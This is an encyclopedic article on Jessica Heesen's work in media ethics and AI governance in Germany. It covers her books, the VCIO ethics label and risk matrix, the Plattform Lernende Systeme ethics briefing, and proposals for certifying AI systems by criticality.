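# Jessica Heesen on media ethics and AI governance in Germany

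## Media ethics and the digital public sphere, up to 2016

Jessica Heesen is a German philosopher who works on the ethics of media and information technology. She leads a research group at the International Centre for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW) at the University of Tübingen. She also co-heads the law and ethics working group of Plattform Lernende Systeme, Germany's government-funded network of about 200 experts that publishes advice on AI. Her original field, media ethics, had long dealt with the editors, broadcasters and legislators who decide what the public reads and sees. As search engines and social networks automated more of that selection, questions about journalism also became questions about algorithms, and Heesen's work expanded to include them.

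Heesen received her doctorate from the University of Stuttgart in 2006, according to the library record RelBib's *Heesen, Jessica*, which lists her as a philosopher and literary scholar. She then completed her habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which authorised her to teach philosophy, according to a biography from the Karlsruhe art and media centre, ZKM's *Jessica Heesen*. From 2013 to 2017 she ran a junior research group on media ethics at the IZEW, supported by the university's Excellence Initiative funding. The group led to a permanent research focus, according to IZEW's *Research Focus Media Ethics and Information Technology*. In 2026 IZEW's *Research group* page listed the group as "Media ethics, philosophy of technology & AI" and gave Heesen's title as Prof. Dr. She also sits on the three-member board that runs the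 centre, according to IZEW's annual review, *Jahresrückblick 2025* (2025). A profile from a Bavarian research institute, bidt's *Prof. Dr. Jessica Heesen*, also lists an advisory post with the federal research ministry's privacy platform and a seat on the steering committee of Tübingen's centre for digital education.

The German word for the public sphere, *Öffentlichkeit*, can also mean publicness or the public. In media ethics it means the shared space of communication in which citizens form opinions on common affairs. Mahl and Jarren, in *Öffentlichkeit*, call it a central democratic norm that makes the acts of governments and courts visible, so that citizens can control whoever holds power, and that should allow citizens to take part. A town with many newspapers and channels can still lack a working public sphere if nobody can find out what the council decided.

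Media ethics is the study of how people and institutions should act when they produce, distribute and use media. Information ethics addresses the same question for computers and the internet. Its typical topics, according to Heesen's *Informationsethik* (2021), include surveillance, the design of systems around values, and how transparent machines are to their users. Much of her early work is about why the two fields can no longer be separated.

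### The first book

Heesen's dissertation came out in 2008 as *Medienethik und Netzkommunikation* ("Media ethics and online communication"). The media ethicist Ingrid Stapf summarised its argument in a review (Stapf 2010). Heesen starts from the idea that media open up the world to people and influence what they take to be real and what they are inclined to do. Media ethics therefore has to judge this influence as well as individual acts, such as printing a false report.

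Heesen then divides the public sphere into three. The observing public sphere concerns how a picture of reality forms, the socialising public sphere concerns how people form their identities, and the political public sphere concerns how a society decides what to do. She derives the political public sphere from the need for democratic control over the consequences of action. On this account, a critical public can exist only if the digital divide, the gap between people with and without access to the technology, is closed so that everyone can take part in public debate.

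In the middle of the book, Heesen compares broadcasting with the internet and finds a different idea of freedom in each. On the internet, freedom means independence from all restrictions, whether norms or material limits. Broadcasting rests on an autonomy shaped by norms and context, because the law assigns broadcasters the task of providing a forum for competing opinions. Legislators looked after the common good in broadcasting, but in interactive media the initiative has to come from the participants, with institutions to protect diversity and independence. Heesen thinks the two systems can complement each other.

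Heesen's most unusual proposal is a right to stay out of electronic communication. She wanted a plurality of opinions and of ways to experience reality, but the latter disappears when electronic communication becomes total. Because giving up a television is no longer enough to escape it, she proposed "IT-free areas", partly as real places and partly as a thought experiment, to preserve values such as spontaneity and freedom from purpose.

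Stapf was not persuaded. She asked whether demanding such zones patronises the users whose autonomy the book defends, how anyone would enforce the demand, and whether the line between IT and the rest of life is perhaps visible only to a generation that learned to draw it. Heesen's zones were both a thought experiment and a regulation, and the question about enforcement is a weaker objection to the former. Stapf's criticism of how the book treats self-regulation has held up better. She found that it reduced self-regulation to legal foundations and individual responsibility, and so gave too small a role to online providers, who are not just individuals. Heesen's later work gives providers much more attention. A 2018 article she published with seven colleagues examines how the relations of responsibility between different actors bear on the common good, according to the abstract in the University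 of Tübingen's *Jessica Heesen publishes new article in "Publizistik"* (2019). Stapf has since joined Heesen's research group.

### "A rock in the surf?"

In 2013, Heesen asked whether media ethics still had a firm foundation. She raised the question in *Ein Fels in der Brandung?* ("A rock in the surf?"), a short proposal for a talk at the annual meeting of Netzwerk Medienethik, a German network of media ethicists (Heesen, 2013).

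One of the two problems Heesen identifies is that the concept of media has widened. Computing and broadcasting converged, and information technology spread into every area of life, up to the "internet of things", so media were no longer tied to the television set, the cinema or the newspaper. Philosophers and cultural theorists were also broadening the concept. Some used "media" or "information" as the basic category for describing reality itself. Used this broadly, the concept no longer distinguishes media from anything else, and the subject of media ethics becomes unclear.

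The other problem is that the values of media ethics have become less firm. Most people in the field accept media freedom, publicness and a duty of care, but the justification for these values is in question. They rest on a universal idea of civil rights, as set out in the UN's human rights declaration and in liberal constitutions. Since the debates over postmodernism, many ethicists have tied moral validity to particular cultures and ways of life, and Heesen thought media ethics had not yet dealt with the consequences. "Publicness" and "truthfulness" also mean something different online from what they meant for a daily paper.

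Heesen's argument begins with freedom of action. Ethics is a doctrine of right action, and telling people how they ought to act presupposes that they can act. Every normative theory therefore has to recognise and preserve freedom of action, at least indirectly. Universalists and cultural relativists can both accept this without resolving their disagreement. For the media, Heesen takes the principle to mean protecting plurality in its many aspects.

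The argument is clever but thin. It shows that no ethical theory can disregard freedom of action, but not how much freedom is enough or whose freedom should yield when two people's options conflict. Getting from freedom of action to plurality in the media also requires the premise that people who encounter only one view of the world have fewer real options. Heesen's first book had supplied roughly that premise, but the 2013 proposal does not state it.

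Heesen argues that if surroundings help to produce norms, media ethics must study how media technology affects individuals and society, as well as whether particular acts are justified. This raises a difficulty, because a state or a company can also arrange information so that people behave "morally". Censorship does this, and so, in a way, does support for public broadcasting. Heesen holds that both need a justification. She also proposes limiting the field to technical media and the means by which people exchange meaningful language, which excludes broader theories of information but still covers nearly any device with a screen.

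IZEW's *Media Ethics in an Interdisciplinary Perspective* describes the programme of Heesen's junior research group, which is based on a distinction between two kinds of interaction. In explicit interaction, the user controls what happens, for instance by typing a query. In implicit interaction, a system analyses the user's behaviour in the background and adapts the results. Both alter how people perceive the public sphere, but implicit interaction does so without anyone having chosen it. Public communication was previously framed by laws, broadcasting corporations and newsrooms, each with a known set of values. The group wanted to find out what replaces them, and whether the new spaces bring people together or separate them.

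### The 2016 handbook

Heesen edited the *Handbuch Medien- und Informationsethik* ("Handbook of Media and Information Ethics", 2016). The 378-page volume has 48 entries by 46 authors, with seven parts between the introduction and the appendix.

| Part | Entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts | 5 | Philosophy and sociology of media, media studies, ethics of technology, applied ethics |
| Guiding values | 4 | Freedom, truth, public sphere, responsibility |
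| Governing the media | 3 | Media law, the mandate of broadcasters, voluntary regulation |
| Journalism | 6 | Quality, news value, agenda setting, embedded and advocacy journalism, protection of sources |
| Problematic content | 5 | Propaganda, discrimination, violence, pornography, privacy |
| Challenges of information technology | 13 | Surveillance, informational self-determination, algorithms, big data, pervasive IT systems, open data, anonymity, cyberwar and others |
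| Separate ethical debates | 12 | Internet, advertising, images, hackers, robots, information justice, values in design and others |

The largest part of the volume is about information technology. The theologian and economist Ulshöfer (2017) reviews the volume at length in *Medienethik im digitalen Zeitalter* and quotes the editor's starting point. For Heesen, the field evaluates and steers what individuals, institutions and society do, so that information and communication technology takes a socially acceptable form. It also covers each person's responsibility in developing, spreading and using that technology. This programme is normative, since steering conduct is part of its task. The introduction again calls the basic values largely uncontroversial and gives seven examples, adding independence, balance, truth and privacy to the three from 2013.

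Heesen wrote the entry on freedom herself (*Freiheit* (2016), pages 52 to 58). Its central claim is that a media public sphere expresses individual and collective freedom and puts it into practice, so it has to aim at a freedom that people realise in solidarity with one another. This sentence comes almost unchanged from her first book, although she had since changed her mind about the reach of the field. In her view, freedom of expression is more than each speaker's private possession, because speakers need a common space and share responsibility for its condition.

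Several authors cover automated selection in the handbook. In *Algorithmen*, Nele Heise (2016) defines algorithms as unambiguous instructions for solving problems and calls them an important foundation of today's media systems. According to Ulshöfer, the entries by Heise, Philipp Richter (on big data) and Dietmar Kammerer (on surveillance) share the concern that the technology restricts or reorganises people's freedom of action. Richter adds that society can shape these processes through public debate and regulation. Klaus Wiegerling, who wrote on pervasive IT systems, wants ethical assessment to begin while engineers are still developing a system.

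Andreas Kaminski's entry on virtual reality discusses a design model called parallel communication, which gives users channels to the system, to each other and to the developers, so that they can see what the system does and change it. Kaminski writes that the model reaches its limit where a system is opaque even to the people who built it, and that one then has to question in principle whether to use the technology at all. He wrote this in 2016, before the question arose for large language models.

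Ulshöfer, who held a research fellowship at Tübingen but was on leave from it, called the book an excellent overview and recommended it to students and experts alike. She praised its structure and the variety of its contributors, and concluded that digital developments had made the separation of media ethics from information ethics untenable. Her only serious objection was that justice has no entry among the guiding values. She suspected that Heesen had relied on the supposedly uncontroversial canon and so stayed with the classic topics. The handbook does have an entry on information justice, but it appears in the last part, among the special debates. The omission matters because an ethics that starts from freedom of action needs some rule for cases where one group's options are reduced to expand another's, and theories of justice supply such rules.

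Debatin (2017) reviewed the *Handbuch Medien- und Informationsethik* and noted the absence of a different value, transparency, which was becoming more important in digital communication. He also found the individual entries excellent, but thought they were too loosely connected, especially in the two long parts on technology and on separate debates. He would have liked an introduction to each part. There seems to have been no second edition.

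### A ranked news feed

A regional newspaper might sort its articles for each reader by how likely that reader is to click on them. A technical assessment would compare the predictions with the actual clicks. The system would pass if it was fast and stable and the article a reader opened was nearly always among the top five. A report on the council's plan to close a swimming pool could rank 90th for most readers. By this measure, that ranking would be correct, because most of them would not have clicked on the report.

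Heesen's three public spheres raise questions that click data cannot answer. One is whether two neighbours still get a picture of the same town. Another is how a teenager's sense of who she is changes when her feed keeps showing her own past behaviour back to her. The third, the political question, concerns democratic control over consequences: whether people who use that pool learn of the decision while they can still oppose it. Even a perfectly accurate ranking can fail to inform them in time.

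Heesen's distinction between explicit and implicit interaction also applies here, because readers never asked for this order and may not know that there is one. An assessor would therefore have to check whether readers can see the criteria, change them or switch the sorting off, and would also ask who chose clicks as the goal. An editor who selects by news value follows a professional norm, which Patrick Weber's entry in the handbook describes as ethically binding, but no such norm supports selection by click rate. In a later interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, Heesen said that content which attracts high advertising revenue gets preference. She compared the infrastructure for AI to a road network owned by large US companies, where everyone may drive but the owners decide on the routes, the traffic lights and the speed.

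The obvious remedy is to rank the pool story higher. Heesen's 2013 proposal applies to this remedy too, because promoting an article for the good of democracy also steers information for a moral purpose, and someone has to justify that to the readers. Public broadcasters can cite a legal mandate, which a newspaper's software team lacks. The 2013 theses also don't settle how many residents would have to see the story or who should count them.

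## Turning values into checks for AI systems, 2017 to 2020

In two publications from 2020, Heesen and her co-authors tried to turn values such as transparency and justice into requirements that can be checked. She wrote one with sixteen co-authors from universities, foundations and an engineering association, and the other with three colleagues from the Plattform. Both times, they encountered the questions her 2013 proposal had left open about how much of a value is enough and who decides.

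### The Plattform and its authors

Germany's research ministry founded Plattform Lernende Systeme in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech, the national academy of engineering, which hosts it. According to the platform's progress report *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025), the research minister and acatech's president co-chair it, and the ministry appoints the steering committee. The members come from research, business and civil society. They work unpaid in seven groups, which write discussion papers, guides and recommendations. An office in Munich and Berlin coordinates and publishes the results.

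Heesen belongs to working group 3, which in 2020 still dealt with IT security, privacy, law and ethics together. It now has two sub-groups, one for IT security and privacy and one for law and ethics. Heesen leads the second with Frauke Rostalski, a professor of criminal law and legal philosophy in Cologne. Its subjects include data protection, surveillance, discrimination and liability, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Law and Ethics*. Liability requires both lawyers and philosophers because a learning system keeps acquiring knowledge while in operation. People therefore cannot always trace a malfunction to a human act, yet the law can only hold people and organisations responsible. The working group was still active in 2026, and Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 3* lists interviews with two of its members from that May.

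Heesen's interviews are better evidence of her own views than the group's papers. The *Ethik-Briefing* (2020) has four authors: Heesen, the technology assessment scholar Armin Grunwald, the media theorist Tobias Matzner and the lawyer Alexander Roßnagel. The catalogue entry for the English summary, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Ethics Briefing* (2020), lists the whole working group as author and publisher. No passage is attributed to an individual author. It seems fair to assume that all four stand behind the text, but unsafe to credit any single sentence to Heesen or to treat the text as the view of all 200 members of the Plattform.

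Individual contributions to the other 2020 publication are even harder to separate. Its notes on contributors credit a team in Kaiserslautern with one of the tools, and a footnote traces another to a 2016 paper by the philosopher Christoph Hubig. The only contribution the notes list for Heesen is findings from her projects on value-oriented AI development.

### From a value to a grade

By 2020 companies, governments and researchers had published well over a hundred sets of ethical guidelines for AI. Nearly all named the same values, but it remained unclear how companies should act on them. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering and information technology, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large think tank, set up the AI Ethics Impact Group to work on this. One member was Kaminski, who had written about opaque systems in Heesen's handbook. In *Putting Ethics into Practice in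 Artificial Intelligence*, an article from HLRS, the Stuttgart computing centre where he worked, he explains why the group rejected two options. Writing moral rules into the algorithm would require an international consensus that nobody can reach, and advisory boards inside companies easily become a formality. The group wanted something outsiders could measure and enforce.

The result was the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice*. Its core is the VCIO model, which breaks values down into criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general ethical concern that should guide action. A criterion defines when a system fulfils or violates the value. People usually cannot observe a criterion directly, so they need an indicator, which the group phrases as a question in its tables. The observables are the possible answers, ordered from best to worst.

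Hubig's example of a lake shows that the steps require judgment. Everybody wants good water quality, but people who drink from the lake judge it by the quality of drinking water, while people who fish in it judge it by whether the water sustains the fish. The phosphate level is an indicator for both criteria, but a low level suits the drinkers better than the fish. Somebody therefore has to decide which criterion counts before using a phosphate reading to judge the water.

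The group worked through transparency, justice and accountability for AI. Transparency means that people can explain and interpret a system, including its model and its data. The group gave it three criteria and twelve indicators. The criteria are disclosure of where the data sets come from, disclosure of the model's properties, and accessibility. One indicator is "Is the data's origin documented?" Its answers range from the best, where the developers log all training and operating data and keep track of versions, to the worst, where nobody controls or documents the data. Another indicator covers who has access to information about the data and the model. The four possible answers are everyone, all people directly affected, only intermediaries (such as regulators, researchers and courts), and nobody.

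These answers then have to be combined into a rating. Suppose the developers at the regional newspaper that sorts its articles by expected clicks log all their data and use a model that is easy to inspect, but nobody outside the team can get any information about either. If the best answer to each question earns an A and the worst a G, the system gets two As and a G. Counting A as 1 and G as 7, the average is 3, or a C. Schools average marks in this way, but the group advised against it for AI because it regards every indicator as a necessary condition, so a good result on one cannot make up for a bad result on another. For example, testing for bias is no use if the developer does nothing about the results.

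The group therefore recommended minimum requirements for each grade. If any grade better than a G requires outside access, the newspaper gets a G. The group conceded that a company then has little reason to improve one answer if the overall letter stays the same, and suggested adding a plus sign for such improvements.

The letters go on an ethics label modelled on the energy labels of household appliances. It has one rating each for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The group interpreted some of these broadly. Justice, for instance, covers both discrimination by algorithms and the working conditions of the people who label training data.

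### The risk matrix

The label describes a system regardless of its use. A program that estimates whether convicts will reoffend gets the same letters whether a court uses it in a parole hearing or social workers use it to plan support after release. How good the letters have to be depends on the use, so the group needed a separate tool to determine this. It adopted the risk matrix that Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig had designed in a 2019 regulatory proposal for the federation of German consumer organisations. Krafft co-authored the 2020 report. Zweig did not, but she belongs to the Plattform's law and ethics group.

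The horizontal axis of the matrix is the intensity of potential harm. Assessors consider fundamental rights, the number of people affected and effects on society as a whole. They should not simply multiply damage by probability, since that would put a likely soaking in the rain on a level with an unlikely nuclear accident. The vertical axis is people's dependence on the decision, which has three components:

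- Control: whether a human being stands between the system's output and the action.
- Switchability: whether people can change to another system or avoid the decision altogether.
- Redress: whether they can challenge a decision and have it corrected in reasonable time.

The same recommendation algorithm can fall almost anywhere on this grid. Krafft and Zweig place personalised clothing advertising near the bottom left and personalised access to medicines or therapies near the top right, with search results, job advertisements and election advertising in between. They divide the grid into five classes.

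| Class | What the class requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | No ethics rating; a later check in doubtful cases |
| 1 | An interface for testing the system from outside, and an explanation of its place in the decision process |
| 2 | Full disclosure of input data to the relevant audience; quality figures that others can recalculate |
| 3 | Scrutiny of the data and the learning procedure; only decisions that humans can understand |
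| 4 | No AI component at all, as with autonomous weapons |

Rules such as "a class 2 system needs at least a B for every value" link the matrix's classes to the label's grades. Regulators would assign each application to a class, and the group expected most systems to fall into class 0. It also advised the European Commission, which was then consulting on AI regulation, to replace its division into high and low risk with four or five levels.

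The example most relevant to Heesen's interests is on the harm axis, where the group cites the personalised selection of political news as a possible risk to society even when no individual can show any damage. By this standard, the newspaper's ranking deserves a closer look. But none of the six values on the label directly concerns whether citizens still have a common understanding of their town, so the newspaper could open its files, earn an A for every value and still rank the swimming pool story 90th for most readers.

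### The Ethik-Briefing

The Plattform published the guide in October 2020. According to the Plattform, the working group developed it under Heesen's direction for people who build, sell or use AI. The guide follows a formula from the federal government's AI strategy, "ethics by, in and for design", which means considering ethics from a system's conception to its use. Heesen and her co-authors start before the engineers begin work, because a company's strategy and its plans for making money already influence what it builds.

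They assume that AI should serve the common good, avoid harm, comply with the law and be technically robust. On this basis they set out three values, each with principles that specify it and preconditions for realising it.

| Value | Principles include | Preconditions include |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Autonomy, taking responsibility | Explainability, a choice of products, open interfaces |
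| Justice | Equality, non-discrimination, diversity, fair access, sustainability | Duties to provide information, clear accountability |
| Protection of privacy and personality | Anonymity in public, informational self-determination, integrity of personal identity | Transparency, data minimisation, privacy by design |

The values can conflict and have no fixed ranking. During an epidemic, for example, individual self-determination may have to yield for a time so that everyone has equal access to health care.

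The guide then assigns tasks to developers, providers, users, affected people and politicians. Its example for justice is recruitment software trained on the people a company hired over the past ten years. Most of them were men, so the software learned to rate women lower. Developers should filter out discriminatory variables or use sufficiently representative data, and disclose where the raw data came from. Users should have people check samples of the recommendations, and providers and users should give applicants a way to complain. In general, a human should make the final decision, except perhaps where an automated decision is guaranteed to benefit the user. The guide also calls for a central register where consumers can look up which products contain AI.

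Some of the tasks the guide sets for affected people are less convincing. It advises them to give their data only to reputable providers and, where possible, to withhold details that might lead to discrimination, but a rejected applicant rarely knows which details those were. This advice comes close to shifting companies' duties onto customers, which the guide forbids companies to do by pointing to customers' free choice. The guide does recognize part of the problem, adding that avoiding a technology has disadvantages and that people need real alternatives.

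To find out whether the values work in practice, the Plattform interviewed three of its member companies. Deutsche Telekom had adopted guidelines in 2018 and built them into its security and privacy assessment of new products. SAP had an internal handbook and an external advisory board. The start-up datanizing tried to make its text analysis transparent by comparing it to a Swiss army knife. None of the three feared that ethics would be a competitive disadvantage, but companies that join a network for responsible AI are not a random sample. Their measures also differ in substance. A check that every new product has to go through can stop a product, while datanizing's comparison may help customers understand what the tool is for but would leave almost all of the twelve questions about transparency unanswered.

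In Plattform Lernende Systeme's interview *Ms Heesen, what principles should be followed for the responsible development*, Heesen divides such measures into weak and strong regulation. Weak regulation consists of codes of ethics that companies or professional societies adopt, while strong regulation consists of legal and state requirements in the form of certification. Both depend on ethical values, which someone still has to formulate for each area of application. By this division, Telekom's guidelines are weak regulation. The ethics label could be either, because a manufacturer might adopt it voluntarily or a state might require it.

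Her example in the interview is SyRI, a program the Dutch social affairs ministry used to look for people who might be receiving benefits in error, until the courts prohibited it. She argues that with systems this sensitive, caseworkers must understand the program well enough to overrule it, the authority must make sure the program it buys is reliable and non-discriminatory, and developers must test for discrimination. In acatech's *Develop and apply AI responsibly*, she states this as a rule of thumb: the higher the risk, the more weight ethical principles should have during development.

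### Can anyone measure a value?

Both publications assume that people can translate values into requirements and then check them. In *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, Herzog and Blank (2024) object to a common version of this idea, in which people demand clear, actionable rules, or guidance from outside ethics "experts", in order to speed up the adoption of AI or create trust. They argue that meeting this demand easily amounts to technical implementation in a new arrangement. They want ethical reflection that includes many people, among them those with first-hand knowledge of the subject, and shared institutions to support it.

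The 2020 *Ethik-Briefing* opens by saying that lack of trust is a main reason why people do not accept AI, and presents the guide as a response. Also in 2020, the AI Ethics Impact Group wrote that developers can generally handle technical challenges but not ethical dilemmas, and so need straightforward guidance.

In its report, the AI Ethics Impact Group replies that nobody can deduce criteria from values, or indicators from criteria. Each step involves a new normative decision, which people have to argue for and negotiate. The group calls its tables work in progress, neither comprehensive nor detailed enough for direct use. On this reading, VCIO records the outcome of ethical reflection rather than replacing it, and does so in a form that outsiders can examine and dispute, which is more than a list of values offers.

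This is a good answer for the people who draw up the tables, but less so for those who use them. The group looks forward to purchasing departments that automatically filter product catalogues by ethics rating. Buyers who do this see only a letter, not the argument behind it. The indicators also tend to measure what is easy to verify, such as whether documents, contracts or complaints offices exist. These things matter, and false claims about them are easy to expose, but they fall some way short of what most people mean by justice.

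### VCIO as a specification

VDE (2022) announced a technical specification based on VCIO, with ratings from A to G, and published it that April. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out detailed tables for five values. It no longer rates environmental sustainability separately but includes it under fairness, the new name for justice. It keeps the question about the origin of data but makes the answers stricter. An A now requires structured datasheets that record who collected the data, by what method, and how they handled it. The specification also allows assessors to skip certain indicators, whereas in 2020 the group had considered all of them necessary.

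The specification omits the risk matrix, Krafft and Zweig's half of the framework, which determines when a C rating is not good enough. Hauschke and Hildebrandt describe a product's qualities independently of its risk and leave it to companies, users or governments to set minimum levels.

Negotiation was also limited. In 2020 the group had called for an extensive process with all stakeholders to fix the grades, but VDE's procedure for such specifications does not require all stakeholders to take part, and VDE published no draft for comment. Bosch and an industry forum initiated the work. The project group included people from BASF, Siemens, SAP and the testing company TÜV Süd, along with researchers and a think tank, but nobody from a consumer association or a trade union. Heesen is not listed as a member, though her Tübingen colleagues Thilo Hagendorff and Wulf Loh are. The project group's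 rather one-sided membership matters a great deal if VCIO depends on negotiation to answer Herzog and Blank's criticism.

In 2025, Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) argued that VCIO lacks principles, because a value describes a desirable state but does not specify what a developer should do. Hillerbrand had co-written the 2020 report. They inserted principles between values and criteria and called the result VPCIO. Their three values are well-being, justice and understanding, and they treat transparency as a principle. The *Ethik-Briefing* had treated it as a precondition, and the AI Ethics Impact Group as a value. The difference is partly one of vocabulary, but it affects the label, which has room only for values.

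Martin and colleagues tried their model on a robot that searches for radiological hazards and on a program that swaps faces in images. They concluded that developers have to adapt the indicators to each context. For the robot, they added a criterion about uncertainties in detection, which would make little sense for many other products. Such adaptation is hard to reconcile with a label that is supposed to rate every system in the same way before anyone knows its purpose.

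The KIT team adopted many of the specification's criteria, and VDE still presents the document as one of its building blocks for demonstrating trust in AI. Large companies helped write it, but there is little sign so far of products carrying the label.

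## Certification and levels of risk, 2020 to 2026

An ethics rating from A to G is of little use unless somebody has checked it. Such a check is called a conformity assessment, and it tests whether a product or process meets set requirements. The maker, the customer or an independent third party can do it. Certification always requires an independent body to confirm, usually for a limited time, that the product meets set standards. From 2020 on, Heesen and changing groups of colleagues from the Plattform tried to work out which AI systems need a certificate.

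### Why AI is hard to certify

In April 2020, Heesen and five co-authors set out the problem of certification in *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* ("Certification of AI systems"), a short discussion paper that ends with a list of open questions.

A certificate describes a system at one moment, but many AI systems keep learning in operation. Even if the learning is stopped, a worn sensor may start to deliver poor data or the setting may change, so that the unchanged program makes mistakes it did not make in the test. The results are also hard to explain, because they rest on statistical correlations and often come from a model whose steps nobody can easily retrace. It is also unclear whether an examiner should assess the data, the algorithm, the finished product, or the product together with the people who work with it.

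Heesen and her co-authors still expected a good deal from certification. Most consumers cannot judge an AI system themselves, but a certificate would let them compare products and learn what to look for. It would also help to settle who is liable when something goes wrong. Developers would know from the start which criteria to plan for, and companies could more easily choose what to buy. European makers might also gain an advantage over American and Chinese competitors if "AI made in Europe" became a trusted brand.

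They were equally worried about costs. Fixed testing fees are a greater burden for a start-up than for a large company, and an uncertified product could be cheaper, reach the market sooner and still be good. They wanted a certificate that would guarantee standards without over-regulation. But they didn't estimate what one would cost, so their hope for a European brand and their fear for small firms were both guesses.

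### Criticality

In November 2020, Heesen, Jörn Müller-Quade and Stefan Wrobel took up the open questions with 17 other authors in a white paper also called *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*. Müller-Quade works at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and Wrobel heads Fraunhofer IAIS, an applied research institute for AI. The German trade union confederation and companies such as Bosch and SAP were represented, but no consumer organisation was.

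They tied the need for certification to criticality, a measure of the dangers an AI system may pose in a given use. The higher the criticality, the stronger the case for regulation. The idea goes back to Krafft and Zweig's risk matrix and again has two sides.

One side is possible harm to human life and to other things the law protects, such as privacy or the environment. Assessors ask how severe the harm would be, how long it would last, whether anyone could bring it under control, and how likely it is given how widely people use the system. Links to other systems usually make control harder because an error can spread, but they can also help if those systems have safeguards that catch the error.

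The other side is people's room to act: whether they can avoid the system, switch off some of its functions or choose another product, and whether they have the information to do so in practice. A system that acts more autonomously tends to leave them fewer options.

A system is highly critical when it could do great harm and people have little room to act, but Heesen and colleagues insisted that assessors have to weigh these two factors and cannot simply offset one against the other. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which is highly autonomous and may leave its owner no way to intervene while out of the house, yet can be quite harmless. It becomes more critical if it collects data about the home and sends them to the manufacturer or to third parties, even though the owner's ability to intervene is unchanged. A danger to human life weighs heavily even where people have many ways to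 intervene, and a well-secured autonomous robot may be safer than one that depends more on its operator.

The price of this flexibility is that two careful assessors can disagree. The white paper has no thresholds, and its authors said that setting them would take studies of many more cases as well as a public debate. They did rank some examples, however:

- Spam filters and plagiarism software need no certificate, though makers can adopt a code of conduct or seek a certificate voluntarily.
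- An algorithm that allocates university places needs certification by an accredited third party.
- Credit scoring by companies with great market power needs certification by a state body.
- Self-driving cars need official approval, a test against the law itself.
- Remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, may call for restrictions or a ban.

For cases between the spam filter and the university places, there are milder obligations, such as requiring makers to declare that they follow their own rules. The second side of criticality matters in the credit example because a rejected borrower can try elsewhere if one small lender uses a bad score, but not if nearly every lender buys that score from the same company.

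Where the state requires certification, it also decides who assesses criticality. Everywhere else, companies or developers assess it themselves. To keep companies from avoiding certification by rating their own products as harmless, the white paper calls on the state to define the critical uses.

### What examiners would check

The white paper has six minimum criteria, which examiners should check for every system they certify. The table gives one or two of the questions that come with each criterion.

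| Minimum criterion | Sample question about the product |
|---|---|
| Transparency, traceability, verifiability and accountability | Can others check how the system reached a decision, and from what data? |
| Functional safety and reliability | Is there a safe way to break off an operation that the AI controls? |
| Avoiding unintended effects on other systems, people and the environment | Does the system have mechanisms against longer-term harm? |
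| Justice, as equality and non-discrimination | Are its predictions well calibrated? |
| Protection of privacy and personality | Does it use as little data as possible, and only for a set purpose? |
| Self-determination | Do people know that they are dealing with AI, and whether they can intervene? |

Calibration is one of the few properties on the list that an examiner can calculate. If a program gives each of 100 applicants a 70 per cent chance of finishing a course, about 70 of them should finish it, and this should hold for women as well as for men. A calibrated program can still wrongly turn away a larger share of suitable candidates in one group than in another. For most of the other questions, such as "Is the system transparent?", two examiners would still need something like the VCIO tables to reach the same answer.

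Four further criteria are voluntary, and meeting them would earn a "certification plus": open interfaces; usability and good working conditions; sustainability; and clear limits on what the system does, including calling in a human in difficult cases. The *Ethik-Briefing*, published a month earlier, had named sustainability as a principle of justice and open interfaces as a precondition of self-determination. Heesen and colleagues limited the minimum requirements to preventing obvious and immediate dangers. That choice is defensible, but it is in some tension with their own account of criticality, because open interfaces help to prevent monopolies, and people have less room to act without a choice of products.

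Examiners can apply the criteria to a product or to a process. Product certification examines what a system does and how it works, including its data, its specification and the goal it optimises. A footnote uses Facebook's news feed to show why the goal matters. The feed is optimised for a high level of interaction and therefore rates posts with negative emotions as more relevant. This comes close to Heesen's questions about the public sphere. An examiner who took the footnote seriously would ask the regional newspaper why it ranks articles by expected clicks, a question that none of the ethics label's six values directly required.

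Process certification covers how a company develops, introduces and maintains its systems. For discrimination, product certification tests whether the system treats people fairly, while process certification checks whether the company has procedures to prevent unfair treatment. Good procedures make a good product more likely and help to establish responsibility after a failure, but they cannot replace a test of the resulting system. The white paper recommends certifying either the product or a mixture of product and process.

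Its authors were sceptical about certifying people. Developers could take a course on risks and proper procedure and receive a certificate, but it was disputed whether the benefit would justify the expense. They thought certifying whole manufacturers was often impractical, and suggested rating them as a possible alternative.

### Testing again

Systems should have their first product test before they go on the market. Those that keep learning should then be retested at regular intervals, as cars are for roadworthiness, especially if their use is critical. The intervals can grow longer if nothing unusual is found, or if the manufacturer can prove that further learning cannot make the system less safe. A new test should be compulsory after a recall.

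For these repeat tests, Heesen and colleagues proposed a "freeze" procedure. The maker preserves an earlier version, and the examiner compares the current one with it to see whether and how the system has changed. If the university program now ranks the same hundred applications differently, for example, the examiner can investigate the differences. The comparison does not show whether the new ranking is better. It can also miss the problem that the April paper described, in which the program stays the same while the world around it changes. Two identical versions will give the same results on old test cases, even outdated ones, so examiners also need new data.

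They proposed saving money by retesting only the parts that have changed, such as a car's lane-keeping assistant. They added that a new component can affect the rest of the system in unforeseen ways, so testing the part alone is not always enough.

### The 2021 paper and the Commission's draft

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law on AI with four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel responded that November with *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* ("Criticality of AI systems in their respective contexts of use"), the fuller account of criticality announced in the white paper. Krafft and Zweig were among the co-authors.

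They supported the Commission's general approach but objected to its list of areas in which AI always counts as high-risk. They wanted each case assessed in its context. In acatech's *AI regulation*, Heesen gives the example of software that detects hate speech, which seems fairly unobjectionable unless a totalitarian state uses it to find and remove criticism.

For such assessments, Heesen and colleagues proposed additions to the criteria in the Commission's draft. The draft considered the number of users when assessing harm. They also wanted to consider how often people use a system, how long a dangerous situation lasts and how easily someone can control it. They distinguished harm to individuals from harm to society, which can be greater than the sum of the individual harms, and included dangers to the stability of democracy. To the criteria for room to act, they added the chance to opt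 out or change settings, the practical ability to make an informed decision, and competition between providers. Their comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the draft's criterion of dependence already covered whether people could reasonably opt out.

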